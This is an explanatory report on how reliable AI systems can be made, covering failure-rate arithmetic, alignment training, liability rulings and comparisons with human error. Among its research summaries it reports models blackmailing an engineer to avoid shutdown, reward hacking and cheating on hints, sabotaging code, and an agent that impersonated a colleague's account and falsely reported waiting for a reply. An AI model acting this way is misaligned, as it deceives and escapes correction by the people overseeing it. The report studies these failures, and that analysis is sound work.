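# How close to 100 per cent reliable AI behaviour can be made, and how that compares with human reliability

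## What a failure rate measures and what alignment techniques do

An AI system that responds correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and handles ten million requests a day fails ten thousand times a day. Whether that is a good record depends on how serious the failures are. Hardly anyone would mind if ten thousand people each got one clumsy sentence in an email, but ten thousand wrong drug doses would get the service shut down.

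Companies train AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to follow instructions, tell the truth and keep to rules. This training and the safeguards around it are called alignment techniques because they are meant to bring a system's behaviour into line with what its developers and users intend. They mostly work, but the systems still sometimes invent facts, break rules and give dangerous help. People disagree about how much that matters. Some think critics hold AI to a standard of perfection that no employee or tool has ever met. Others think a small failure rate means something different when a system runs in millions of copies, when strangers attack it on purpose, or when nobody can undo its mistakes. Both sides cite numbers that are easy to misread.

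### Rates, exposure and severity

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. It needs a stated unit, because failing in one per cent of answers is very different from failing in one per cent of tasks or one per cent of working years. Engineers often count reliability in nines. Two nines is 99 per cent, three nines is 99.9 per cent, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems near the top of this scale can still differ widely. Over a million queries, three nines means 1,000 failures and five nines means 10, though both systems would look close to perfect on an ordinary test of a few hundred questions.

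Exposure is how many opportunities to fail a system meets in use. Severity is how much harm a failure does, and whether anyone can undo it. Expected harm is the three multiplied together:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity

If each of the ten thousand daily failures above costs €2 of somebody's time, the expected harm is €20,000 a day. A system with five nines and the same traffic fails only 100 times a day, a hundredth as often. But if each of those failures costs €1,000, the expected harm is €100,000 a day, five times as much.

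Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also multiply the probability of a violation at a single opportunity by its expected severity. They add a caution about agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, files or a payment system. Most of an agent's failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average over them depends on a handful of events, some of which may not have happened yet.

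A failure rate also depends on the conditions under which it is measured. Safety testers usually choose difficult or hostile prompts, so the failure rate on their tests is not the failure rate in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to estimate the rate in use directly. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later found in live traffic. The largest error was for a form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a good score in training without doing the job). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, and they attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Even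 at the measured rate, more than 99.9 per cent of replies were free of this behaviour, but ten million replies a day would still include about 3,500 cases.

### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Arguments about AI reliability rely mostly on two formulas. The first applies to a task with many steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability p to the power n. At 99 per cent per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and the chance of success falls below half at step 69. At 99.9 per cent per step, the same task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and the chance of success stays above half for nearly 700 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue that once accuracy per step is already high, a gain that looks trivial on a short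 test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

The second formula gives the probability that an event with probability q per attempt happens at least once in k attempts, which is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is one per cent, the result is about 63 per cent over 100 attempts and about 95 per cent over 300. In practice q differs from one request to the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a separate probability for each query, and finds that much of the risk often comes from the few worst ones. If 99 out of 100 queries draw out the bad behaviour half a per cent of the time and the other does so half the time, the average is still just under one per cent, but the chance of at least one failure rises to about 70 per cent. A test of a few hundred queries can easily include none of the bad ones that a service answering billions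 will receive.

Both calculations assume that steps fail independently, and real systems depart from this. In an extreme case, if 99 tasks in 100 go perfectly and the other fails at every step, the average success rate per step is still 99 per cent, but 99 per cent of the 100-step tasks succeed, rather than the 37 per cent expected under independence. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect when it tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent software jobs. One of the better models, GPT-5.5, passed 94.9 per cent of the jobs one at a time. If failures were independent, it would pass 35 per cent of 20-job chains, but it passed 72.7 per cent. Some of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate job, but some seems real, because a model that copes with the early jobs in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones too.

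Correlated errors are a disadvantage when one system checks another. Two independent checkers who each miss one error in 100 will together miss one in 10,000, but two copies of a model with the same blind spot will still miss one in 100. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence that the failures are independent.

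Correcting errors along the way also raises the chance of completing a task. If each step fails one time in 100, and a check catches and repairs nine of every ten errors, the effective failure rate falls to one in 1,000 and the chance of completing a 100-step task rises to about 90 per cent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this approach much further by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and giving the model one at a time. By the simple formula, a 50 per cent chance of finishing a million steps would require fewer than one error per million.

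Without such scaffolding, agents may not catch their own errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review the full records of 95 failed runs. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover, but it suggests that the information needed for a correction is often available and unused. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reports success rates both above and below what simple compounding predicts, so p to the power n can serve as a baseline but is a poor forecast.

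### Kinds of failure

If a model is asked the same question thirty times and goes wrong three times, in three different ways, the failure is random, and another try or a majority vote will probably fix it. If it gives the same wrong answer all thirty times, the failure is systematic. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and asking again doesn't help.

Kim and colleagues found a systematic error in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. In one of their puzzles, the model has to work out how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, with the names and numbers varied. When the blue fraction was two sevenths, the model repeatedly got the multiplication wrong (in one example, it gave 12 instead of 24), and about 82 per cent of its failures on that puzzle involved that fraction. Majority voting made the pattern clearer because it removes random errors and leaves systematic ones.

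On harder work, errors can instead be mostly inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which does not. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance. These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who studied easy sums that the models nearly always get right. Hägele and colleagues found that as models get bigger, they become more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The errors that remain on simple, high-volume tasks may well be ones that repeat from run to run.

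Two further kinds of failure, correlated and adversarial, depend on how people use the system. Correlated failures tend to occur together. An accountant who misreads a new tax rule gets her own clients' returns wrong, whereas a million copies of a model that misreads it get a million clients' returns wrong in the same week. An adversarial failure is one that somebody searched for and provoked. The average failure rate over ordinary users is a poor guide to adversarial failures, because an attacker looks for the worst query rather than a typical one and can try again.

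The distinction between competence and alignment cuts across all of these. In a failure of competence, the system was working towards the right result and got it wrong, as with the golf balls. In a failure of alignment, it did something it was not meant to do, even if it did it skilfully. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates mistakes from misalignment because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Hägele and colleagues associate misalignment with bias and liken variance to industrial accidents. This is useful shorthand, but the golf-ball error is almost entirely bias and involves no wrong goal.

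Some cases are hard to classify. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged in to the office chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent was certainly incompetent, but it also altered a staff account that it had no authority to change.

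### How the main alignment techniques work

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The model produces a reply piece by piece, drawing each piece from the probabilities it has learned. The training text includes lies, insults and scheming villains, so the raw model gives some probability to all of them, and alignment training then shifts the probabilities.

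In learning from ratings, people (or another AI model) compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. Developers train a separate model to predict these judgements, then adjust the original model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that, in the ideal result, the new probability of a reply x is proportional to its old probability times exp(r(x)/β), where r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a bad reply starts with a probability of one per cent and scores five points below the alternatives, with β at one, its probability falls to about 7 in 100,000. No finite score brings it to zero. The scores also depend on the raters' judgement, so a bad reply that raters like becomes more common.

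Training on written principles starts from a document that sets out how the system should behave. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls its document a constitution. A model can rewrite draft replies to fit the document, and developers then train on the rewritten versions. They can also train on essays and stories about an AI that follows it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) measured the effect in staged scenarios that tempted a model to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on examples in which a model only refused to misbehave lowered misconduct from 22 per cent to 15. Examples that also gave good reasons brought it to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much of that material brought it to about 1 per cent. In a separate trial, documents and stories that did not target blackmail cut the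 blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19. Nobody can write an example for every situation, and the researchers hypothesise that where examples are scarce, the model falls back on what it absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, showed no misconduct on these tests, but the researchers say this is no guarantee for situations outside them. In July 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four further kinds of misconduct in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

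In reinforcement learning on good conduct, the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring conduct more likely. The model learns only from behaviour that comes up during this training. One common method draws a few replies to each prompt, four in the experiment described next, and trains the model on the differences in their scores. When a bad behaviour appears in only one reply in 100, all four replies are free of it about 96 per cent of the time, and the model learns nothing about it from that round.

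He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, built a model that cheated by copying planted wrong hints on 70.3 per cent of the questions it could otherwise answer. This kind of practice reduced the rate to 6.6 per cent, but it rose to 12.4 per cent after further training on unrelated reasoning problems. Their own method, which starts some practice runs halfway through a bad reply so that the model learns to recover, reduced the rate to 2.0 per cent, and it rose to 4.1 per cent after the further training. On a second, smaller model, all the methods they compared ended between 4 and about 5 per cent, so the size of the rebound varies, and neither model reached zero.

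Separate filters inspect a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which guards against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which needs more compute and reads the reply together with the question. Over 1,700 hours of paid and expert attacks turned up no single attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. The system refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, against 0.38 per cent for an earlier version. Refusal rates matter because a stricter threshold lets fewer dangerous replies through but also refuses more innocent users. At ten million exchanges a day, 0.05 per cent is 5,000 refusals. The model behind the filter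 can still write the forbidden answer, and the paper states that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

Training the model does not necessarily remove that ability either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, relays the argument that safety training often covers up abilities without removing them. It also describes a method closer to deletion, in which developers strip a dangerous subject out of the text a model first learns from. Models treated this way stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on biological threats. The method suits specialist knowledge, but it is hard to see how anyone would use it to strip out lying, which appears throughout most of what people have written.

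### Standard, rate and remainder

Arguments about perfect reliability tend to mix up three questions. The first is what standard to apply, which is for courts, regulators, customers and employers to decide. They may use the human baseline, which is the failure rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions, or they may ask for more or less than that. The second is what failure rate the system achieves, which has to be measured, with the unit and conditions stated. The third is whether better training would remove the residual failure rate, the part that remains after training and safeguards, or whether a structural limit keeps it there. A structural limit is a bound that more training of the same kind would not shift.

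Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The fall in the failure rate from 15 per cent to 3 and then to 1 in Anthropic's experiments shows that better training was still reducing failures, but not whether there is a minimum rate that training cannot get below. A spam filter may be good enough for anyone's purposes even if it has such a minimum. A system that suggests drug doses may have no minimum and improve every month, but still be unfit for hospital use today.

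## An airline's chatbot and the standards set for employees, tools and products

In the much-discussed case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, ruled on a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Air Canada offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. Its chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced fare if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after the journey.

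Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and asked for the refund well within the 90 days. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that this employee said anything about when to claim it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a refund.

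Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of a website more than another.

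Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This required a duty of care towards the customer, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, and a loss resulting from the customer's reasonable reliance on it. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The award was C$20 too low on the decision's own figures, because Rivers used C$1,630.36 for the fares Moffatt paid, which add up to C$1,640.36, and overstated the cost of one discounted ticket by C$10.

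Rivers did not ask how often the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of system it was, and the decision mentions no evidence of how the airline had tested it, so one wrong answer was enough to make the airline liable. The exchange took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the reply may well have been scripted. If so, the failure was systematic, and everyone who asked the same question got the same bad advice.

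Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially", though he expects many similar cases to follow.

Seven months after the chatbot case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a similar case involving a promise by a human employee, *RA v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2024). Volcanic smoke had diverted a family's flight from Vancouver to Victoria. At about half past midnight, a WestJet employee told them to find their own hotel and promised that the airline would cover their costs. They spent C$784.90, but WestJet paid only C$354.10, citing limits in its policies. Peter Mennie, who decided the case, held the airline to its employee's promise and ordered it to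 pay the rest.

Mennie treated the promise as an agreed change to the contract, so the family did not have to show that anyone had been careless, whereas Moffatt had to show carelessness. The comparison is imperfect because WestJet's employee made an offer to one family, while Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a standing policy. A human agent who misdescribed the policy would probably have exposed Air Canada to the same negligence claim. The two decisions do not seem to set a harsher rule for the chatbot than for a human employee.

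### Care, employment and products

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy how much of a medicine to take, is told twice the safe dose, and falls ill. If a pharmacist gave the answer and the customer sues the pharmacist, the usual test is whether the pharmacist took reasonable care. In California, according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". A pharmacist who took as much care as a competent colleague would have taken is not liable for a wrong answer, so the standard allows for some errors.

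The customer could sue the pharmacy company instead. An employer is vicariously liable for what employees do in the course of their work, according to a Best Lawyers commentary on the Air Canada case. The company pays for a pharmacist's carelessness even if it hired and trained them well. A lawyer interviewed by Out-Law News thought Air Canada was drawing on this doctrine when it likened its chatbot to a servant or representative. If so, the argument was self-defeating, because the doctrine generally makes employers pay for their servants' mistakes.

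If software gave the answer, the customer might be able to claim for a defective product without having to prove carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this kind of liability to software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "the public at large is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This standard does not require perfection, and an older product is not defective just because a better one exists. But a warning label does not excuse an otherwise defective product, and a manufacturer that designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm.

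The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. A person injured by an AI system does not have to explain how the system works.

The Directive would not have helped Moffatt, because it leaves out purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI agents that handle money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses. The Directive may not cover even the pharmacy case. It excludes information as such, such as e-books, and lawyers could argue over whether a wrong dose on a screen is a software malfunction or merely bad information.

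EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and five with no visible progress. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament.

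National versions will also differ on whether manufacturers can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Most of the laws and drafts that Inside Privacy reviewed keep this defence, but Finland's draft does not. The difference matters for rare failures, because a company whose system fails in a way that no test could have revealed might escape liability in Germany but have to pay in Finland.

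American courts have so far said more about care. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the reply falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist was suspicious and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the suit failed on three independent grounds: a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters could not show fault, and he could not show harm.

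Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would invent things. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took". It found that OpenAI had used reasonable care, citing what it called industry-leading work to reduce errors and repeated warnings to users, as Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. He also points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard by which courts then judge it.

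The reasonable care standard can be more lenient towards a chatbot's owner than towards an employer. When an employee carelessly misleads a customer, the employer is liable even if it trained the employee well. When a chatbot misleads a customer, there may be no careless person, and a court applying reasonable care will look at how the company built and checked the system. Air Canada lost its case with no such evidence on record, while OpenAI had plenty on record when it won.

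California has since barred a defence like Air Canada's. Its *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still contest causation or foreseeability. Other American claimants want courts to treat chatbots as products. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) mentions seven lawsuits, all filed in California in 2025, over the suicides of ChatGPT users. If courts accept that approach, OpenAI's liability will depend much less on how much care it took.

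### The argument that AI faces a double standard

The law does not demand flawless machines, but many people think the public does. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents the road-safety offices of American states. In the association's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he complains that Americans have expected driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" human driving that kills more than 36,000 people a year. He wants the standard to be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags.

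Suppose driverless cars had half the human death rate and took over half of all driving. Human drivers would have caused 18,000 of the 36,000 deaths a year in that half, and the cars would cut these to 9,000. Each year that regulators held the cars back until they were nearly perfect, 9,000 more people would die. By the same reasoning, people who insist on a human are choosing more harm wherever a machine fails less often than humans do and exposure and severity stay the same.

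David Heinemeier Hansson, a programmer and co-owner of the software company 37signals, calculates that if one manufacturer's self-driving cars did half of America's driving and were twice as safe as people, the company would be responsible for roughly 10,000 deaths a year. He doubts that it could survive this legally or politically. He expects a similar standard where less is at stake. A customer-service bot might have to be wrong no more than once in 10,000 answers for customers to prefer it to a person who is wrong once in 100. He does not defend this attitude, but suspects that people find it easier to forgive other people.

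### Experiments on tolerance of machine error

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested whether people avoid a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. Participants forecast how well business students would do, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some first watched the model make forecasts and saw how far off it was. All of them then chose whether to stake their bonus on the model's next forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's on the students and 90 to 97 per cent more on the airline task. In the first experiment, about two thirds of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, against about a quarter of those who had. Even people who had seen the model outperform the human tended to choose the human's forecasts.

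This mistake cost participants money, but they may not have been demanding perfection. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that many more people chose to use the model, despite its errors, when they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

Researchers have mostly studied the standard for driverless cars by asking people what they would accept. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. A fourfold reduction in the American death toll would leave 9,000 deaths a year, and a hundredfold reduction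 would leave 360.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. They found that people distrust algorithms and overrate their own driving. Someone who believes she drives more safely than 80 per cent of the population will see no benefit in a car that is safer than 70 per cent of it. She applies the same standard to the car and to herself, but misjudges how well she meets it. Better information about her own driving ought to help, but the researchers found these beliefs hard to change.

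Newer studies find the asymmetry in some settings but not others. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, Julian De Freitas, Xilin Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that when a driverless car was in an accident that was not its fault, participants held its maker more liable than they held a human driver in the same position. This was apparently because the unusual car drew their attention and they imagined ways it might have avoided the crash.

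Edmond Awad and colleagues found something different in 2020, when they asked people to allocate blame for the death of a pedestrian hit by a car that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one of the two had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

The broadest evidence comes from *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a review by Xin Qin and colleagues (2025) that pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and to prefer humans otherwise. These findings don't support a general rule that machines must be perfect. However, most of the studies recorded opinions about described situations, and people can behave quite differently when using an actual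 product.

More than a billion people use AI, in many cases under a notice that its answers may be wrong. People also keep satnavs, which sometimes send drivers down dead ends, and smoke alarms, which sometimes go off over burnt toast. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the airline responded by planning an update. Some politicians think AI is treated too leniently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports on an argument in the European Parliament over whether to revive rules on AI liability, during which a Green member said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The Commission had earlier withdrawn a proposed directive on the subject, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews a legislator who wants to fill the gap.

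Tolerance for errors seems to depend on how severe they are and who bears the risk. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe can check the answer and loses little if it is bad, whereas a pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a driverless car. Chauncey Starr estimated in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones that others impose on them. His figures were rough, but they suggest that part of what looks like prejudice against machines is an ordinary dislike of imposed risk. This cannot be the whole explanation, because human drivers impose risks on pedestrians too.

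### Reasons for a stricter standard

The most common reason for holding AI to a higher standard than people is scale. Suppose 10,000 customers a year ask an airline about refunds, and each wrong answer costs the customer C$650. If each of 200 human agents has a one per cent chance of misunderstanding the policy, about two of them will, and customers will lose around C$65,000 in total. If a single chatbot has a one per cent chance of getting the policy wrong for everybody, the expected loss is also C$65,000, but there is a 99 per cent chance that customers lose nothing and a one per cent chance that they lose C$6.5 million.

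So scale alone makes the bad outcome larger but leaves the average no worse. The larger loss matters if it could bankrupt someone or if nobody would notice until the damage was done. But one correction fixes every copy of the chatbot at once, while an airline would have to find and retrain the two confused agents. The EU Directive already takes some account of copies, since a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one proven defective. For refunds, where mistakes surface quickly and money can put them right, scale seems a better argument for monitoring than for a lower permitted failure rate. The argument for a lower rate is stronger where many people could be physically hurt at once.

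Accountability is another reason. Wei Jiang, a finance professor, argues in Emory University's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* that legal remedies assume an agent with motives that the law can influence, deter or punish. A pharmacist knows she may lose her licence if she gives out wrong doses, whereas a chatbot has no licence to lose. Jiang proposes attaching liability to outcomes, so that the firm pays regardless of what the system "intended".

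That reply is partly right, because firms respond to costs even if software does not. It requires someone to pay when the system fails, but does not by itself require the system to fail less often than a person. It is weaker for small losses, which rarely reach a court. An airline that misleads a thousand customers and pays C$812 to the one who sues has little reason to change. However, written records make a machine's failures easier to prove than a person's, if the customer can get them. Moffatt could produce a screenshot of what the chatbot wrote, whereas customers who rely on a phone call often have only their own word.

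Some people also distrust AI because its errors are unfamiliar. A person who can explain tax law can usually do simple multiplication, and managers rely on such patterns when they decide whose work to check. A language model can explain tax law well and still get the multiplication wrong, so its successes are a weaker guide to where it will fail. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung found that people lost more trust in other AI systems after reading about a government AI system's failure than they lost in other officials after reading about an official's failure. The researchers regard this as overgeneralising. It probably is when the systems are unrelated, but the reasoning is sound for copies of the same model, because they share systematic failures.

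Unfamiliar errors can also be useful, because a pharmacist and a machine that make different mistakes can catch each other's, as long as somebody checks. If a pharmacist reviews each dose the machine suggests, the pair could be safer than either alone, even if the machine fails as often as a person. But when the answer goes straight to a customer who can't judge it, unfamiliar errors are a good reason to want a lower failure rate than a person's, at least until developers have learned where the errors occur.

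## How often people fail at their work

About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Humans are very reliable agents* (Alyssa Vance, 2022) converts this into a failure rate per decision by assuming that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile. On that assumption, drivers fail fatally about once in every ten billion decisions, a reliability of ten nines (99.99999999 per cent).

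Her other examples work the same way. Before the pandemic, airlines flew about 40 million flights a year, and a handful ended in fatal crashes. If a handful means four, and each flight gives the pilots 100 chances to crash, they fail about once in a billion chances, or nine nines. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, or about 25 billion a year. One employee had lost their job for yelling racial slurs at a customer, and Vance guessed that about one such incident a year makes the news and that nine others do not. Ten incidents among 25 billion customers is one in 2.5 billion, slightly better than nine nines. (For drivers and pilots, the percentages in her post have one nine more than her ratios support.)

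AI systems of the time were far behind these figures. The best models for reading handwritten digits got about 99.9 per cent right. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had reached about 99.997 per cent with models that generate text, or one failure in about 33,000. Vance thought the gap helped to explain why self-driving cars kept disappointing people while image generators improved quickly. Most tests of AI measured average performance, but driving depends on the worst cases. She had met the problem when working on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, where the language model was not allowed to write its own lines and could say only what people had approved in advance.

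She called her numbers rough, but was confident that humans would come out many orders of magnitude ahead however anyone did the sums.

### Objections to the estimate

The figure of 100 decisions a mile is a guess, and the result depends on it. The same death rate gives eight nines if drivers make one decision a mile and twelve if they make 10,000. A failure rate per mile avoids this problem because it doesn't require defining a decision.

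Several readers of the post objected that most driving errors do no harm because the driver corrects them. A driver who drifts towards the next lane steers back, and the error never appears in the statistics. Vance counted only the errors that nobody corrected in time, whereas a model that misreads a digit has failed as soon as it answers. One reader suggested letting the digit reader answer "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2 per cent of images, which might raise its reliability on the rest to six or seven nines. Drivers do something similar when they slow down for an object they don't recognise. Other readers doubted that allowing a model to say "I don't know" would work on harder tasks.

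Other readers gave engineers some of the credit for human reliability. Road and vehicle designers have spent a century making human mistakes less deadly, and surgery killed far more patients before hospitals improved their tools, procedures and training. Jobs that people could not do safely have mostly disappeared or changed until people could do them. One reply was that this doesn't matter to an employer, because people are still the safer choice if they work reliably within a framework of training and procedures that machines can't use. That seems right for an employer choosing today, but engineers could rebuild the framework, which was designed around human errors, to allow for a machine's errors.

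Vance's figures also leave out deliberate harm. She compared 500 accidental gun deaths a year in the United States with ten billion rounds of ammunition sold, or one death per 20 million rounds. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 48,000 American gun deaths in 2022, most of them suicides and homicides. Counting all of these deaths raises the rate to about one per 200,000 rounds and lowers reliability by two nines. The change is small for pilots, since one respondent counted only eight suicides by pilots on commercial flights in fifty years. The same respondent argued that murder resembles misalignment rather than error. The distinction is reasonable, but anyone comparing people with AI systems that might be misaligned has to count both errors and deliberate harm.

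### Error probabilities for single actions

Specialists in nuclear safety have been estimating how often people make errors since the 1960s, and their estimates put human reliability far below ten nines. Alan Swain of Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, began by collecting error rates from the assembly of nuclear weapons. He later applied his method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), to power stations. It reached its final form in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), and it is still the best-known method of human reliability analysis.

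An analyst using THERP breaks a job into single actions, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, and draws a tree in which each action branches into success and failure. The handbook's tables supply a basic probability for each failure. The analyst multiplies this probability to allow for stress and other conditions, adjusts it where one error makes another more likely, and subtracts the errors that somebody would catch later. The analyst then adds up the remaining failure branches to get the failure rate of the whole job.

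According to the tables, a worker who follows a written procedure of more than ten steps skips any given step about three times in 1,000 if they tick the steps off, and about ten times in 1,000 if they don't. People misread a digital display about once in 1,000 readings and a dial about three times in 1,000. In good conditions, then, a person gets each action right about 99 to 99.9 per cent of the time. Moderately high stress doubles skilled workers' error rate on step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five on tasks that need constant adjustment. In an extreme emergency, Swain and Guttmann assume that even a skilled worker gets such an adjustment wrong a quarter of the time.

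Suppose an operator has to reopen a valve after maintenance, as one step in a long checklist. Stress doubles the basic error rate from three in 1,000 to six in 1,000. A second operator then checks the valve. Suppose she would overlook a closed valve one time in ten if she knew nothing about her colleague's work. If the two errors are independent, both people fail in 0.006 × 0.1 = 0.0006 of jobs, or six in 10,000.

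In practice she may trust her colleague, or look at the tick instead of the valve. THERP allows for this with five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second person fails when the first has failed, where N is her failure rate if she works independently.

| Dependence | Formula | Checker misses the error | Valve stays closed, per 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
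| Zero | N | 10% | 6 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% | 14 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 33 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 60 |

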